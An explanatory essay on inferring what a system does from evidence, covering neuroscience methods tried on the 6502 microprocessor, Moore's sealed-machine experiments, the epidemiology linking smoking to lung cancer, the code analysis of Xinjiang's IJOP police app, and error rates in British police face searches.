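A regulator can decide whether a company wanted a result, or should have foreseen it, without knowing how the product works. Finding out how it works takes other evidence, and the natural place to look is inside the product. Two cases from outside AI show that looking inside can mislead, and that a cause can be established without doing so. Researchers with complete access to the inside of a games-console chip applied the standard methods of neuroscience and got a misleading account of what its parts did. Doctors showed that smoking causes lung cancer with little more than interviews and death records, decades before anyone could explain in detail how smoke turns a healthy cell into a tumour.

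### A chip whose workings are known

Neuroscientists can seldom check whether a method of studying the brain gives the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the field's methods on a system that engineers understand completely, as a positive control. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and, in an almost identical version, in Atari's home games console.

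The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out. Small stores called registers hold the numbers it is working on, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors, which are electrical switches. Many computer science students learn this account, and a good method for studying the processor should lead towards it.

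An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors are connected. Their simulation tracks the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording could therefore record the whole chip at once and break any one part without disturbing the rest, which nobody can do with a human brain. They treated three games, Space Invaders, Donkey Kong and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal, and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so the chip was only starting the games up.

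The first sign that these methods could mislead came from the wiring diagram alone. An algorithm used to sort brain cells by their connections divided the transistors in one region into several "types", some of which matched real differences in use, such as storing a value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the algorithm had detected differences in where each one sits in the circuit.

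### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent with a microchip. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on, started each game, and counted the game as lost if the system never drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
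| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Anyone with the simulation can repeat the result for the 186 transistors in the last row. But if damage to one of them stops Donkey Kong and leaves the other games running, it is still wrong to conclude that it is a Donkey Kong transistor. Suppose the transistor passes on the carry when the chip adds two numbers, like carrying the one in a sum done by hand. If the opening instructions of Donkey Kong include an addition that needs this carry, and those of the other games do not, damage to the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong, even though its function is to pass on the carry.

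The processor went on sale in 1975, and the oldest of the three games dates from 1978, so running Donkey Kong cannot be the reason any transistor is in the chip. Running the game is therefore not a transistor's function in Wright's sense of the word. In Cummins's sense, the transistor does contribute to starting the game, but it contributes in the same way to any program that needs the same operation.

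The label also depends on choices the experimenters made. If they had tested a fourth game, some of the 186 transistors that stopped only one game would probably have stopped two. Removing a transistor that the chip needs only after the first picture appears would have counted as having no effect. A transistor stuck on can also do damage that removing it would not. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one addition, while they broke its parts. The games mix thousands of operations, just as the tasks neuroscientists give animals mix attention, perception and movement.

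### Patterns in the chip's activity

Another common method is to find what makes a brain cell active. A researcher shows an animal lines at different angles, counts the cell's electrical pulses, or spikes, and plots the count against the angle to get a *tuning curve*. Jonas and Kording treated each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike and plotted the frequency of spikes against the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show directly helps set it. The transistor's activity and the brightness probably both change as the game moves from one stage to the next. The stage of the game would then be a *confounder*, a third factor that affects both and makes them look linked.

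Correlations between transistors were no more helpful. In a sample of 64, most pairs showed little or no correlation, yet a calculation that assumed the transistors switched independently was badly wrong about how often many of them switched together. Researchers have found the same combination in nerve cells and taken it as a clue to how the cells work together. The chip produces it with very simple connections, so the pattern alone reveals little about what a system computes.

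One method counts region A as influencing region B if A's past activity improves predictions of B beyond what B's own past allows. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic. But it missed the influence in the other direction in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two halves of the decoder that work independently. Nobody could have told which of these results were right without the engineers' diagram.

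*Dimensionality reduction* approximates the activity of thousands of parts with a few underlying signals. Jonas and Kording put their recording in a table X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment. They then looked for two much smaller tables, W and H, with no negative numbers, whose product is close to X. H contains the signals over time, and W contains the strength of each signal in each transistor. They chose six signals because six gave the most interpretable result, and compared them with 25 signals known to exist in the chip. One of the six matched the clock that keeps the parts in step, and another matched the switch between reading from memory and writing to it.

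Both matches are real, and similar findings about a brain might have been worth publishing. But the researchers recognised the clock because they already knew the chip had one. The method didn't show what a clock is for, or that the chip adds numbers.

### How far the chip is like a brain

Brains differ from microprocessors in several ways. They evolved, their cells are noisy and of hundreds of kinds, a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, and other regions can sometimes take over from a damaged one. Jonas and Kording accept all of this and advise caution in generalising, but they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip has one kind of part, it does exactly the same thing each time, and they could measure all of it without error.

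That is a good reply to the hope that the same methods will work better on a harder problem, but it doesn't address whether the standard of success is right. Engineers understand the chip as a hierarchy, with transistors grouped into gates and gates into adders. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a hierarchy can summarise the brain. If none can, methods that fail to find one in the chip might still suit brains, though someone would have to show that they do.

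A neuroscientist might also complain that the experiments were crude, since real researchers choose tasks carefully and test hypotheses. Jonas and Kording describe what they tested as the naive use of these methods. They believe that a theory would have helped most, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas says the aim was to highlight some of the deficiencies in what counts as understanding under such methods. The experiments show that a clean, repeatable result can support a false account of what a part does, even when researchers can observe every part, though a single chip can't show how often this happens. The warning applies equally to researchers who switch off parts of an AI model.

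### Experiments on a sealed machine

Jonas and Kording could look inside their machine. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the American mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a machine without looking inside. The experimenter chooses the inputs and sees the outputs. Each machine has a limited number of internal states, and each state produces a particular output. The next state depends only on the input and the present state.

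Suppose we know that a box with one button and one lamp has at most two states. The lamp is on. We press the button and it goes off, and when we press again it comes back on. Since the lamp has been both on and off, the box must have exactly two states, one lit and one dark. The first press showed that the lit state leads to the dark one, and the second that the dark state leads back. Two presses are therefore enough to prove that the lamp will alternate forever as we keep pressing.

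If we don't know how many states the box has, the same two presses prove almost nothing. A box with 1,001 states could count the presses, alternate for the first thousand and then stay lit. Moore proved that for any experiment performed on a machine, there is a different machine that would have produced the same results but would behave differently later. This limit is stricter than the 3/n rule for clean test records, because that rule assumes the trials are independent, and the box's response to each press may depend on how many came before.

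The experiment can show how the box will behave if we know the maximum number of states it can have. If that maximum is n and the lamp alternates through n presses, we have seen the box at n + 1 moments, so it must have been in some state twice. From then on it can only repeat what it did between those two moments, so the lamp must keep alternating. Moore proved a similar result for machines with several buttons. If the number of states is limited and the experimenter can get from any state to any other, one finite experiment, possibly an enormously long one, is enough to identify the machine's behaviour.

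But no amount of pressing can establish the limit, because a larger box could always have given the same answers. We can only set the limit by knowing something about how the box was made. Even then, a large limit doesn't help much in practice. If we count each transistor only as on or off, the 6502 could have up to 2³⁵¹⁰ configurations, a number with more than a thousand digits.

Even a complete experiment identifies only the behaviour. A box with four states in a ring (lit, dark, lit, dark) would alternate exactly like the one with two, and no sequence of presses could distinguish them. Finding out which mechanism the box on the table has requires looking inside it.

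Some experiments also destroy the information they are meant to reveal. Suppose a box has two buttons and a lamp, and starts with the lamp off in one of three states, A, B or C. The left button lights the lamp only from A, the right button lights it only from B, and a press that fails to light it jams the box. If we press the left button and the lamp stays off, the box started in B or C, but we can no longer learn which. With two copies in the same starting state, we could press a different button on each and learn what that state was. Software testers can usually make such copies. Doctors studying lung cancer can't rerun a patient's life without cigarettes, so they have to compare different people.

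### How doctors found a cause

Between 1922 and 1947, deaths recorded as lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 a year to 9,287. Some doctors thought that hospitals had just become better at diagnosing it. Others suspected tobacco, or air polluted by exhaust fumes and dust from newly tarred roads. Ernest Kennaway, a British cancer researcher, had already pointed to cigarettes on the basis of statistical correlations. According to *Medicine and the Public*, his work had little influence because people didn't yet regard statistical explanations as legitimate.

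Doll and Hill (1950), in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients who had other diseases, matched for sex and age and nearly always from the same hospital. They didn't know how many Londoners smoked, so they couldn't calculate the rate of lung cancer among smokers. Their *case-control study* instead used the second group to estimate how common smoking was among similar people without lung cancer.

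Of the 649 men with lung cancer, two were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. The odds of being a smoker were therefore 647 to 2 among the men with lung cancer and 622 to 27 among the others, an *odds ratio* of about 14. When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the *risk ratio*, the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers. This estimate is imprecise because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, but other comparisons also linked smoking to the disease. Among women, who smoked less, 32% of the lung cancer patients were non-smokers, compared with 53% of the others. Doll and Hill also estimated that risk rose roughly in proportion to the amount smoked.

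Doll and Hill then considered other explanations for their results. The interviewers might have questioned cancer patients more closely about smoking, but they had also interviewed 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer, and those people's answers resembled those of patients without it. The cancer could not have made people smoke, since the habit came first. Doll and Hill said they could not think of a common cause that would produce the habit and then the disease 20 to 50 years later. They concluded that smoking is an important factor in producing lung cancer.

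Doll and Hill wrote of the mechanism, "As to the nature of the carcinogen we have no evidence." The only carcinogen anyone had found in tobacco smoke was arsenic, which might have come from insecticides sprayed on the crop. If smoke harms the lungs, smokers who inhale should get lung cancer more often than those who don't, but inhaling seemed to make no difference. Doll and Hill accepted this finding and waited for more research.

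Later studies supplied the missing denominators by following healthy people and counting deaths. Doll and Hill recruited 40,701 British doctors, whom researchers followed for 50 years, according to *Epidemiological science and cancer control*. In an American study from 1958, lung cancer killed 104 of every 100,000 male smokers a year and 10 of every 100,000 non-smokers. By 1964 the US Surgeon General's committee had seven such studies, in which smokers were on average 10.8 times as likely as non-smokers to die of lung cancer. The lowest ratio was 4.9, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*. The committee rejected two further studies, by the American Tobacco Company, that had found no excess deaths among tobacco workers. Both studies compared workers with the whole population, which includes people too sick to work, and didn't record which workers smoked.

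The biological explanation took much longer. In 1996 Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues reported that a product of benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in cigarette smoke, damages a tumour-suppressing gene at the same places where lung tumours often carry mutations.

### How common a hidden cause would have to be

Following people for decades does not remove confounders. R. A. Fisher, the leading statistician of his time and a smoker, suggested that a gene might both make people want to smoke and cause lung cancer. He had some evidence that genes influence smoking. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reports that he found smoking habits differed distinctly in 51% of fraternal twin pairs but only 24% of identical pairs.

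Nobody could test for an unnamed gene. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues instead asked how strongly such a factor would have to be linked to smoking. Suppose smoking is harmless and everything is due to a hidden factor, which a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have. Let the risk of lung cancer be a for people with the factor and b for people without it, where a is larger than b. The risk in each group is then a weighted average:

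risk among smokers = p₁a + (1 − p₁)b

risk among non-smokers = p₀a + (1 − p₀)b

Call the observed risk ratio R. The first line must equal R times the second. Dividing by a and by p₀ and rearranging gives

p₁/p₀ = R + (b/a) × [R(1 − p₀) − (1 − p₁)] / p₀

The term in square brackets is positive, because R is greater than 1 and 1 − p₀ is greater than 1 − p₁. The right-hand side is therefore at least R, and equals R only if nobody without the factor ever gets the disease (b = 0). This is *Cornfield's inequality*:

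p₁/p₀ ≥ R

If smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, a factor that fully explains the difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Even if every smoker has it, no more than 11% of non-smokers can. In realistic cases the requirement is stricter. Suppose 5% of non-smokers have a gene that multiplies the risk by 20. For the gene to produce a ninefold difference, 87% of smokers would need to have it, which is 17 times the share among non-smokers.

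Fisher's twin data suggest that genes affect smoking, but they don't come close to showing anything of this kind, because they are compatible with a gene that is only slightly more common among smokers. A researcher who looked for psychological differences between smokers and non-smokers found the strongest in answers to the question "Do you ever feel like smashing things for no good reason?" Eighteen of 903 smokers said "very often", compared with seven of 903 non-smokers. That ratio of 2.6 is too small for bad temper to explain a ninefold risk, however strongly it promoted cancer.

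Poole (2010), in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, corrects two points in the usual account. Cornfield's proof concerns only how common the factor is in the two groups. That the factor must also raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold is true, but others proved it later. Cornfield and his colleagues also thought that only ratios were useful here, and missed a similar rule for differences. If smoking has no effect, the formulas above give

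difference in risk = (a − b) × (p₁ − p₀)

Since a − b can't exceed 1, the gap between the shares must be at least as large as the gap in risk. This matters for heart disease, because smokers in the 1958 study were only 1.7 times as likely to die of it. Judged by ratios, bad temper might have explained that, since it was 2.6 times as common among smokers. But it was only 1.2 percentage points more common among them, while their risk of dying of heart disease during the study was about 1.3 points higher. Even if bad temper had killed everyone who had it, it would have explained slightly less than the whole difference in risk. Poole conjectures that the neglect of differences delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease, which the Surgeon General didn't state without reservation until 1979.

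Later statisticians combined both requirements. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states that if the factor is x times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk by y, it can fully explain an observed risk ratio R only if xy/(x + y − 1) is at least R. Setting x = y gives the *E-value*, R + √(R² − R), the minimum strength a confounder needs if both links are equally strong. For a risk ratio of 3.6, the example in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026), the E-value is 6.66. For a ratio of 9, it is about 17.5.

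This argument shows how much more common a hidden factor would have to be among smokers to explain the link, so people can look for one, though it doesn't prove that smoking causes cancer. The 1959 paper reported that nobody had found or suggested such a factor, and a trait nine times as common among smokers would have been hard to overlook. In a commentary that Schield quotes, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke adds that confounders are easier to imagine when the risk ratio is small, so causal claims based on small ratios may need further evidence, including evidence about mechanisms.

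### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson went further in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). They argued that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires evidence both of *difference-making* and of a mechanism linking cause and effect, a view now called the Russo–Williamson thesis. Difference-making means that the effect is more or less frequent when the cause is present. Evidence of a mechanism makes it less likely that a correlation is due to a confounder. Evidence of difference-making is also needed because another process in the body may cancel the mechanism's effect.

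The history of medicine gives the thesis some support, at least as a description of how doctors behave. In Vienna in 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime before examining women in labour, and deaths from childbed fever fell steeply. Many colleagues were unconvinced, partly because his explanation, that doctors carried particles from corpses, didn't fit the medicine of the time. Germ theory later supplied a mechanism. But the case counts against the thesis as advice about what doctors should believe, because mothers died during the delay.

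Critics such as Alex Broadbent object that epidemiologists can establish a cause while the mechanism remains a black box. Doll and Hill's conclusion of 1950 seems to be a clear example. The case is less clear by 1959, because the evidence then included laboratory experiments as well as epidemiology. Ernst Wynder, one of Cornfield's co-authors, had helped to show that cigarette tar painted on the skin of mice produces tumours. Something in tar can therefore cause cancer, but how smoking produced tumours in the lungs was still largely unknown.

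Williamson's later statements of the thesis require only evidence that some mechanism exists that could account for the correlation, not details of how it works. Good clinical or population studies can provide some of that evidence. This weaker version fits the smoking case much better, but a researcher who has shown that chance, bias and confounding are unlikely may already have satisfied it, because whatever makes those three unlikely also makes it likely that some mechanism exists.

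Expectations about mechanism can also mislead. Joseph Berkson, an American statistician, found it "quite incredible" that smoking should cause all the diseases that were more common among smokers. He wrongly assumed that a real cause would have a more specific effect. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such beats often precede sudden death. A large trial then found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Jeremy Howick, another critic of the thesis, uses this case to argue against reasoning from mechanisms. The trial's result is evidence against relying on a mechanism alone, which Russo and Williamson also reject.

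The more modest view, close to Vandenbroucke's, seems right. How much a mechanism adds depends on how many other explanations the statistics cannot rule out. Few other explanations fit a ninefold risk that rises with the dose, but dozens may fit a risk ratio of 1.3 from one study, and in that case a well-tested mechanism could settle the question.

### The effect of a part and its job

The transistor experiment was better controlled than anything Doll and Hill could do. Jonas and Kording changed a single part and compared the result with an otherwise identical chip, so no confounder could explain the failed game. Their finding that a certain transistor must work for Donkey Kong to start is therefore an extremely secure causal claim. But it would be a mistake to infer what a part is for from what happens when it fails.

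Doll and Hill never needed to take that step. They claimed that smoking raises the number of people in a population who get lung cancer. Testing that claim requires comparing similar groups and limiting how much hidden differences between them could explain, but the claim holds whichever substance does the damage. Researchers could study in the same way whether voice cloning increases losses from fraud, without knowing how the software makes a voice.

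Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, compare a mechanism to the wiring behind a light switch. People rightly say that the switch turns on the light, and they ignore the wiring until the bulb fails. The evidence of 1950 was enough to advise people to stop smoking, but it didn't show how to make a safer cigarette. If arsenic from insecticide had been to blame, farmers could have changed their insecticide and people could have gone on smoking.

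A claim about what a part does has to hold in situations nobody has tried. Someone who knows that a transistor carries the one in additions can predict that removing it will break a fourth game whose opening instructions need that carry, whereas someone who calls it the Donkey Kong transistor will expect the game to run.

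## The Xinjiang police app: reading a system's purpose from its code

Jonas and Kording could check their results against the engineers' account of the chip, but outsiders had no such account of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). This police system gathers data about people in Xinjiang and picks out people for officials to investigate. Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From 2016 the authorities there detained people, up to a million by credible estimates, in what they called political education camps.

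Human Rights Watch, a New York campaigning organisation, published an early account of the platform, *China* (2018), based only on outside evidence. The following year, its *China's Algorithms of Repression* described what it had learned by taking apart the app that officials use to communicate with the platform. The investigators used the code to answer questions that they could not answer from interviews, but they also misread part of it.

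### What outsiders knew before they had the code

Police procurement notices listed much of the equipment, including cameras, some with face recognition or night vision, and "wifi sniffers", which record the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints sent data to the platform and received warnings from it. The supplier belonged to CETC, a state-owned military contractor. In March 2016 CETC had announced a contract to build a program that would flag unusual behaviour to predict terrorism.

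Residents experienced the system as a series of puzzling questions. Officials on home visits asked whether families owned exercise equipment. A businessman in Urumqi, the regional capital, had to fill in a form about how often he prayed and whether he had been to any of 26 "sensitive" countries. An official telephoned the mother of a student whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin and asked how long the mother had used her phone number. When she said 11 years, the official told her she was lying and that it was seven.

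Two people told Human Rights Watch that they had seen the platform generate lists of people for the police to round up. Outside evidence had already shown that the platform collected intimate data and that officials used it to detain people, but revealed little about the platform's rules. One official post mentioned villagers who had lost their phone connection because they hadn't paid the bill. The police had also publicised two successes, against a petty thief and someone involved in an unlawful financial transaction. Since the police chose which cases to publicise, these reveal very little about what the platform mostly did.

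### Inside the app

Human Rights Watch obtained version 2.1.2.7762 of the app, dated 20 November 2017, in early 2018, when anyone could download it. Late in 2018 the Berlin security firm Cure53 spent ten days examining it. The firm turned the program back into readable code and altered the app to open many of its screens without logging in.

Officials use the app mainly to collect personal information, to report people, vehicles, objects and events they find suspicious, and to receive "investigative missions" from the platform. If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, for example, the platform sends an officer the dates and the meter reading. The officer visits and picks an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation, farming or tools with no reasonable domestic use. The officer then decides whether the police should investigate further.

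Other missions begin when the platform loses track of a phone, or when the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner. Officials also record whether people use any of 51 network tools that the authorities consider suspicious. These include WhatsApp, Telegram and many virtual private networks, which people use to get round censorship. The platform also looks for people whose phones are registered to someone else, which may explain the call to Aylin's mother.

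Residents had no way to see how the app monitored the officials who used it. A screen called "my score" rated the officials' progress on their tasks, and another, called "leader supervision", let superiors follow that progress. Human Rights Watch concluded that one purpose of the app was to control its users.

The investigators had no username or password and did not connect to the platform's servers. Some screens crashed or came up blank, so they worked out their contents from the code. They could see the form of an alert but not the calculation that produced it. Much of the platform seems to follow simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the owner, investigate". Human Rights Watch suspected the platform was less sophisticated than the authorities claimed, but described the central system as still largely a black box.

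Cure53's *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App “IJOP” 12.2018* (2018) graded its 24 findings by how clearly the code pointed to a violation of human rights. Its index lists three as "proven", one as "evident", 15 as "assumed" and five as "unclear", although the introduction counts four as proven. The grades combine a judgment about software with a judgment about law. For example, the app clearly has a form for recording bank accounts, but this finding is only "assumed" because the code doesn't show what the police do with the information.

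Cure53 also corrected some guesses by its client, Human Rights Watch. Human Rights Watch had found code for looking up books by their ISBN and wondered whether officers used it to check for banned titles. Cure53 found that nothing else in the program used this code. It has the same name as a common barcode-reading library, so the programmers may have acquired it along with other code they needed. Human Rights Watch also thought a screen about "tools" might refer to implements for sharpening things, but it recorded the software on a person's phone.

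Cure53 could not find the 26 sensitive countries either, though it thought the app might store them as codes. Their absence from the app would barely weaken the businessman's evidence, since he had seen the question on a form.

### Was the platform for fighting terrorism?

Human Rights Watch inferred from the app that countering genuine terrorism was not a central goal of the platform. The word "terrorism" appeared on only one page, a form for reporting on phone checks, and many of the behaviours that prompted an investigation had no clear connection with violence. This argument starts from instructions that the builders wrote, whereas Stafford Beer's rule infers a system's purpose from its results.

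The government said mass surveillance was meant to fight terrorism. Xinjiang had suffered attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi, and in March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there in five years. Some of the app fits this account. Its list of 36 types of people marked for special attention includes those who know how to make explosives and relatives of people who blew themselves up. Officers can use the app to report explosive materials, and on some missions they check phones for violent terrorist videos.

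A word count is weak evidence of what a program is for. The code of a program for catching tax cheats may never contain the word "fraud", because the program looks for figures that don't match. Many of the app's other features are about equally likely whether the police were hunting bombers or trying to watch everybody. In both cases they would want to know who was driving a borrowed car or using another person's phone. Cure53 suggested that the police might justify the electricity checks as a way to find cryptocurrency miners or indoor cannabis farms.

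Other entries on the list of 36 are much harder to explain as a search for bombers. According to Human Rights Watch, they include people who have more children than the law allows, who fail to join in activities organised by the Communist Party, or who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm". A sample entry that the programmers left in the code describes a suspect who displays "strong religiousness". All of this is far more probable if the builders were looking for devout or disloyal people.

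The government could reply that such people are what it means by extremists, since Chinese law treats even an "abnormal" beard or a veil as a sign of extremism. Under that definition, the platform does look for extremism. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "genuine" means, which reading the code can't settle. The inference is also better supported for the app than for the whole platform, because at least two other apps supplied the platform with data and its servers may have held rules that no outsider has seen.

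### The code from Face++

On 2 May 2019, Human Rights Watch reported that the app used face recognition from Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, to check people against their identity photographs. The app did contain Face++ code, and a footnote in the original version of the report noted that companies have to buy a licence to use that code. Megvii had said the day before that it had no relationship with the platform. Human Rights Watch printed the denial, but it also named Face++ among the companies it urged to make sure they weren't supporting the crackdown.

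On 27 May Megvii offered better evidence. It said its access logs showed that nobody had ever actively used the Face++ account named in the code. Megvii held these logs, so examining the app could not have revealed them. The company also had a strong motive to clear its name. Biometric Update's *Megvii cleared of supplying biometrics for Chinese surveillance app* reported that the United States was considering sanctions against Megvii and that its planned public share sale appeared to be on hold.

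Human Rights Watch then confirmed independently that the Face++ code, which was in the login function, did not work. That June, Dai's *AI unicorn Megvii not behind app used for surveillance in Xinjiang* reported that Human Rights Watch had published a correction accepting that Megvii seemed not to have collaborated on the app. The corrected report still describes a function that compares faces with identity photographs, but no longer attributes it to Face++.

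The original claim relied on two inferences, from the presence of the code to its use and from its use to its maker's involvement. Both are unreliable, because programmers often leave abandoned code in a finished product and can copy a component without its maker's knowledge. Even a licence would have shown only that Megvii had made a sale.

Cure53 had checked whether any other part of the program used the book-scanning code. That check would not be enough for a component that relies on an outside service, because the program may call the service and get no response. An investigator would have to run the component or see the service's records to find out whether the service responds.

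The correction left open what else Megvii had done. *Uighur repression ‘turbocharged by technology,’ confidential documents show*, from the investigative journalism network ICIJ, describes a document that the research firm IPVM found in December 2020. In it, Megvii and the telecoms company Huawei recorded their work on a face-recognition system with a "Uyghur alert" function. Huawei said it had been a test, and Megvii denied that its technology was designed to target or label ethnic groups. The document is much better evidence of what the two companies were trying to build than an inactive piece of code in another firm's app, though it doesn't show that the police ever used the function.

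### Reasons for detention

The code showed which behaviour could lead to an investigation, but not what happened to the people investigated. A leaked spreadsheet from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang, later provided some of that information. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) reports that the spreadsheet named more than 2,000 detainees whom the platform had apparently flagged, with a short reason for each detention. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of them as close relatives. One woman was listed because she had received four calls in March 2017 from a foreign number, on which Human Rights Watch later reached her sister.

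Officials cited terrorism or extremism in about 10% of cases, but they did not accuse any of these people of committing, supporting or planning violence. About four in five of them were there because of a relative. In the other cases, the reasons often matched the app's categories, such as having links abroad, switching off a phone or using private networks. This evidence supports Human Rights Watch's view of the platform more strongly than the code alone did.

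The list also shows that the app did not contain all the rules. Officials treated the file-sharing program Zapya as especially suspicious, but Zapya is not among the 51 network tools on the list. The rule about Zapya may have been on the servers, in a later version of the app or in instructions to officials.

The list names only people who were detained, so it cannot show what share of those flagged were detained. Some of the written reasons may also have been pretexts. An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that they and their colleagues had at first arrested people who spread terrorist videos, funded a militant group or took part in riots. Later they had quotas to fill, so they arrested drunks and people who argued with their neighbours, and accused them of extremism. On this account, the government's explanation fits the early arrests better than the later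 ones.

The same official said the investigations had become a formality. Officers asked a villager whether he had been working in the fields, and when he said yes they filled in the form. The app's designers had specified a detailed inquiry, but its code could not show how tired officials would carry it out.

### What suppliers told the police

Sales material also indicates a system's purpose, because it describes the uses a seller wants customers to have in mind. The Associated Press (2025) investigated how American companies had supplied China's police. Its reporters collected hundreds of presentations, flyers and posts, many from the companies or from police trade fairs, according to the AP's *How the AP uncovered US Big Tech’s role*. Material from IBM, Dell, Cisco and the hard-drive maker Seagate pitched products as tools for controlling citizens, using Communist Party phrases such as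 "stability maintenance" and "key persons" (people on police blacklists).

A company would have little reason to write this way if it expected the police to use its hard drives for ordinary office work such as payroll. The pitches are therefore strong evidence that the sellers knew of these uses and invited them, much like the advertising in the file-sharing case. They are weaker evidence of what the products could do, since sellers exaggerate. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm advertised a laptop with "all-race recognition", but the advertisement doesn't show how well the feature worked. Reporters also tend to quote the most striking examples, so the quoted pitches don't show how typical such language was.

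Until August 2025, the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher's website described DNA kits for the Chinese police as "designed" for the country's population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans". The wording could mean that the company wanted the police to single out minorities, or that it had made sure the kits worked on everyone. The customer and the date make the first reading more believable, but a laboratory's test records would be better evidence than the wording.

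IBM and the other companies that responded said they had complied with all laws and export controls. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from AP's investigation* also quotes IBM as saying that any present abuse of its older systems "was not contemplated by IBM decades ago". Leaked emails show that IBM's agents in China sold i2 software to the Xinjiang police in the 2010s. One of those agents, Landasoft, later copied the software and used the copy as the basis for a policing platform that tagged hundreds of thousands of people as potential terrorists. IBM's sales material can help show what IBM wanted i2 used for, but we have to judge the copy's purpose from what Landasoft wrote, built and sold.

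## British police face searches: what wrongful arrests do and do not measure

Nobody outside the Xinjiang police has been able to test how often their platform flags the wrong person. In Britain, a laboratory has measured how often the software that police use for face searches returns the wrong face, and the government published the results in December 2025. As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. At least two people have to accept a wrong face before it leads to an arrest, so the number of wrongful arrests depends on them as well as on the software.

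### From a photograph to an arrest

A search begins with a *probe image*, a picture of an unknown person from a security camera, phone, doorbell or social media. The criminal justice blogger Russell Webster explains that the software turns the face into a list of numbers, called a template, and calculates how similar it is to other templates. The police compare the probe image with about 19 million custody images, photographs of people they have detained, which they share through the Police National Database. The software lists the images with the highest similarity scores and can leave out any that score below a set *threshold*.

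According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's work, forces make around 25,000 of these searches a month. A trained operator looks at the faces on the list and passes any convincing match to an investigating officer, who also reviews it. Police policy treats a match as intelligence, so officers must look for other evidence before they act on it. A record of arrests therefore describes the combined work of the software, the operator and the officer.

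### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested only the software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory used images of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) to search about 180,000 real custody images, which showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer. The software put the right person at the top of the list in all but three. In another 3,914 searches the laboratory left the volunteer's own picture out of the database, so any face that the software returned was wrong. The *false positive identification rate* comes from these searches alone:

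false positive identification rate = searches that return at least one face above the threshold ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database

The rate depends heavily on the threshold, as the laboratory's results show.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong face returned: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
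| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

When the probe showed a Black volunteer who was not in the database, the software returned somebody else in 5.5% of searches. This figure is not the chance that a Black person will be wrongly flagged, or the share of matches that are wrong. The person at risk is the one returned, who is in the database because the police once detained them. Most of the people wrongly returned belonged to the same group as the person in the probe.

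At a threshold of 0.80, nearly the whole difference between Black and white subjects came from women. The error rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The figure for Black women is imprecise because only 60 took part and many searches used pictures of the same women. Its standard error of 2.6 points gives a range of roughly 5% to 15%. The white rate of 0.04% has a standard error as large as the rate itself, as expected if one volunteer's pictures caused every error. The laboratory has shown convincingly that the Black and white rates differ, but the true ratio between them could be well above or below 100.

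Raising the threshold to 0.90 moved the inequality from false matches to missed ones. The software returned no wrong faces, but it found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the Black ones.

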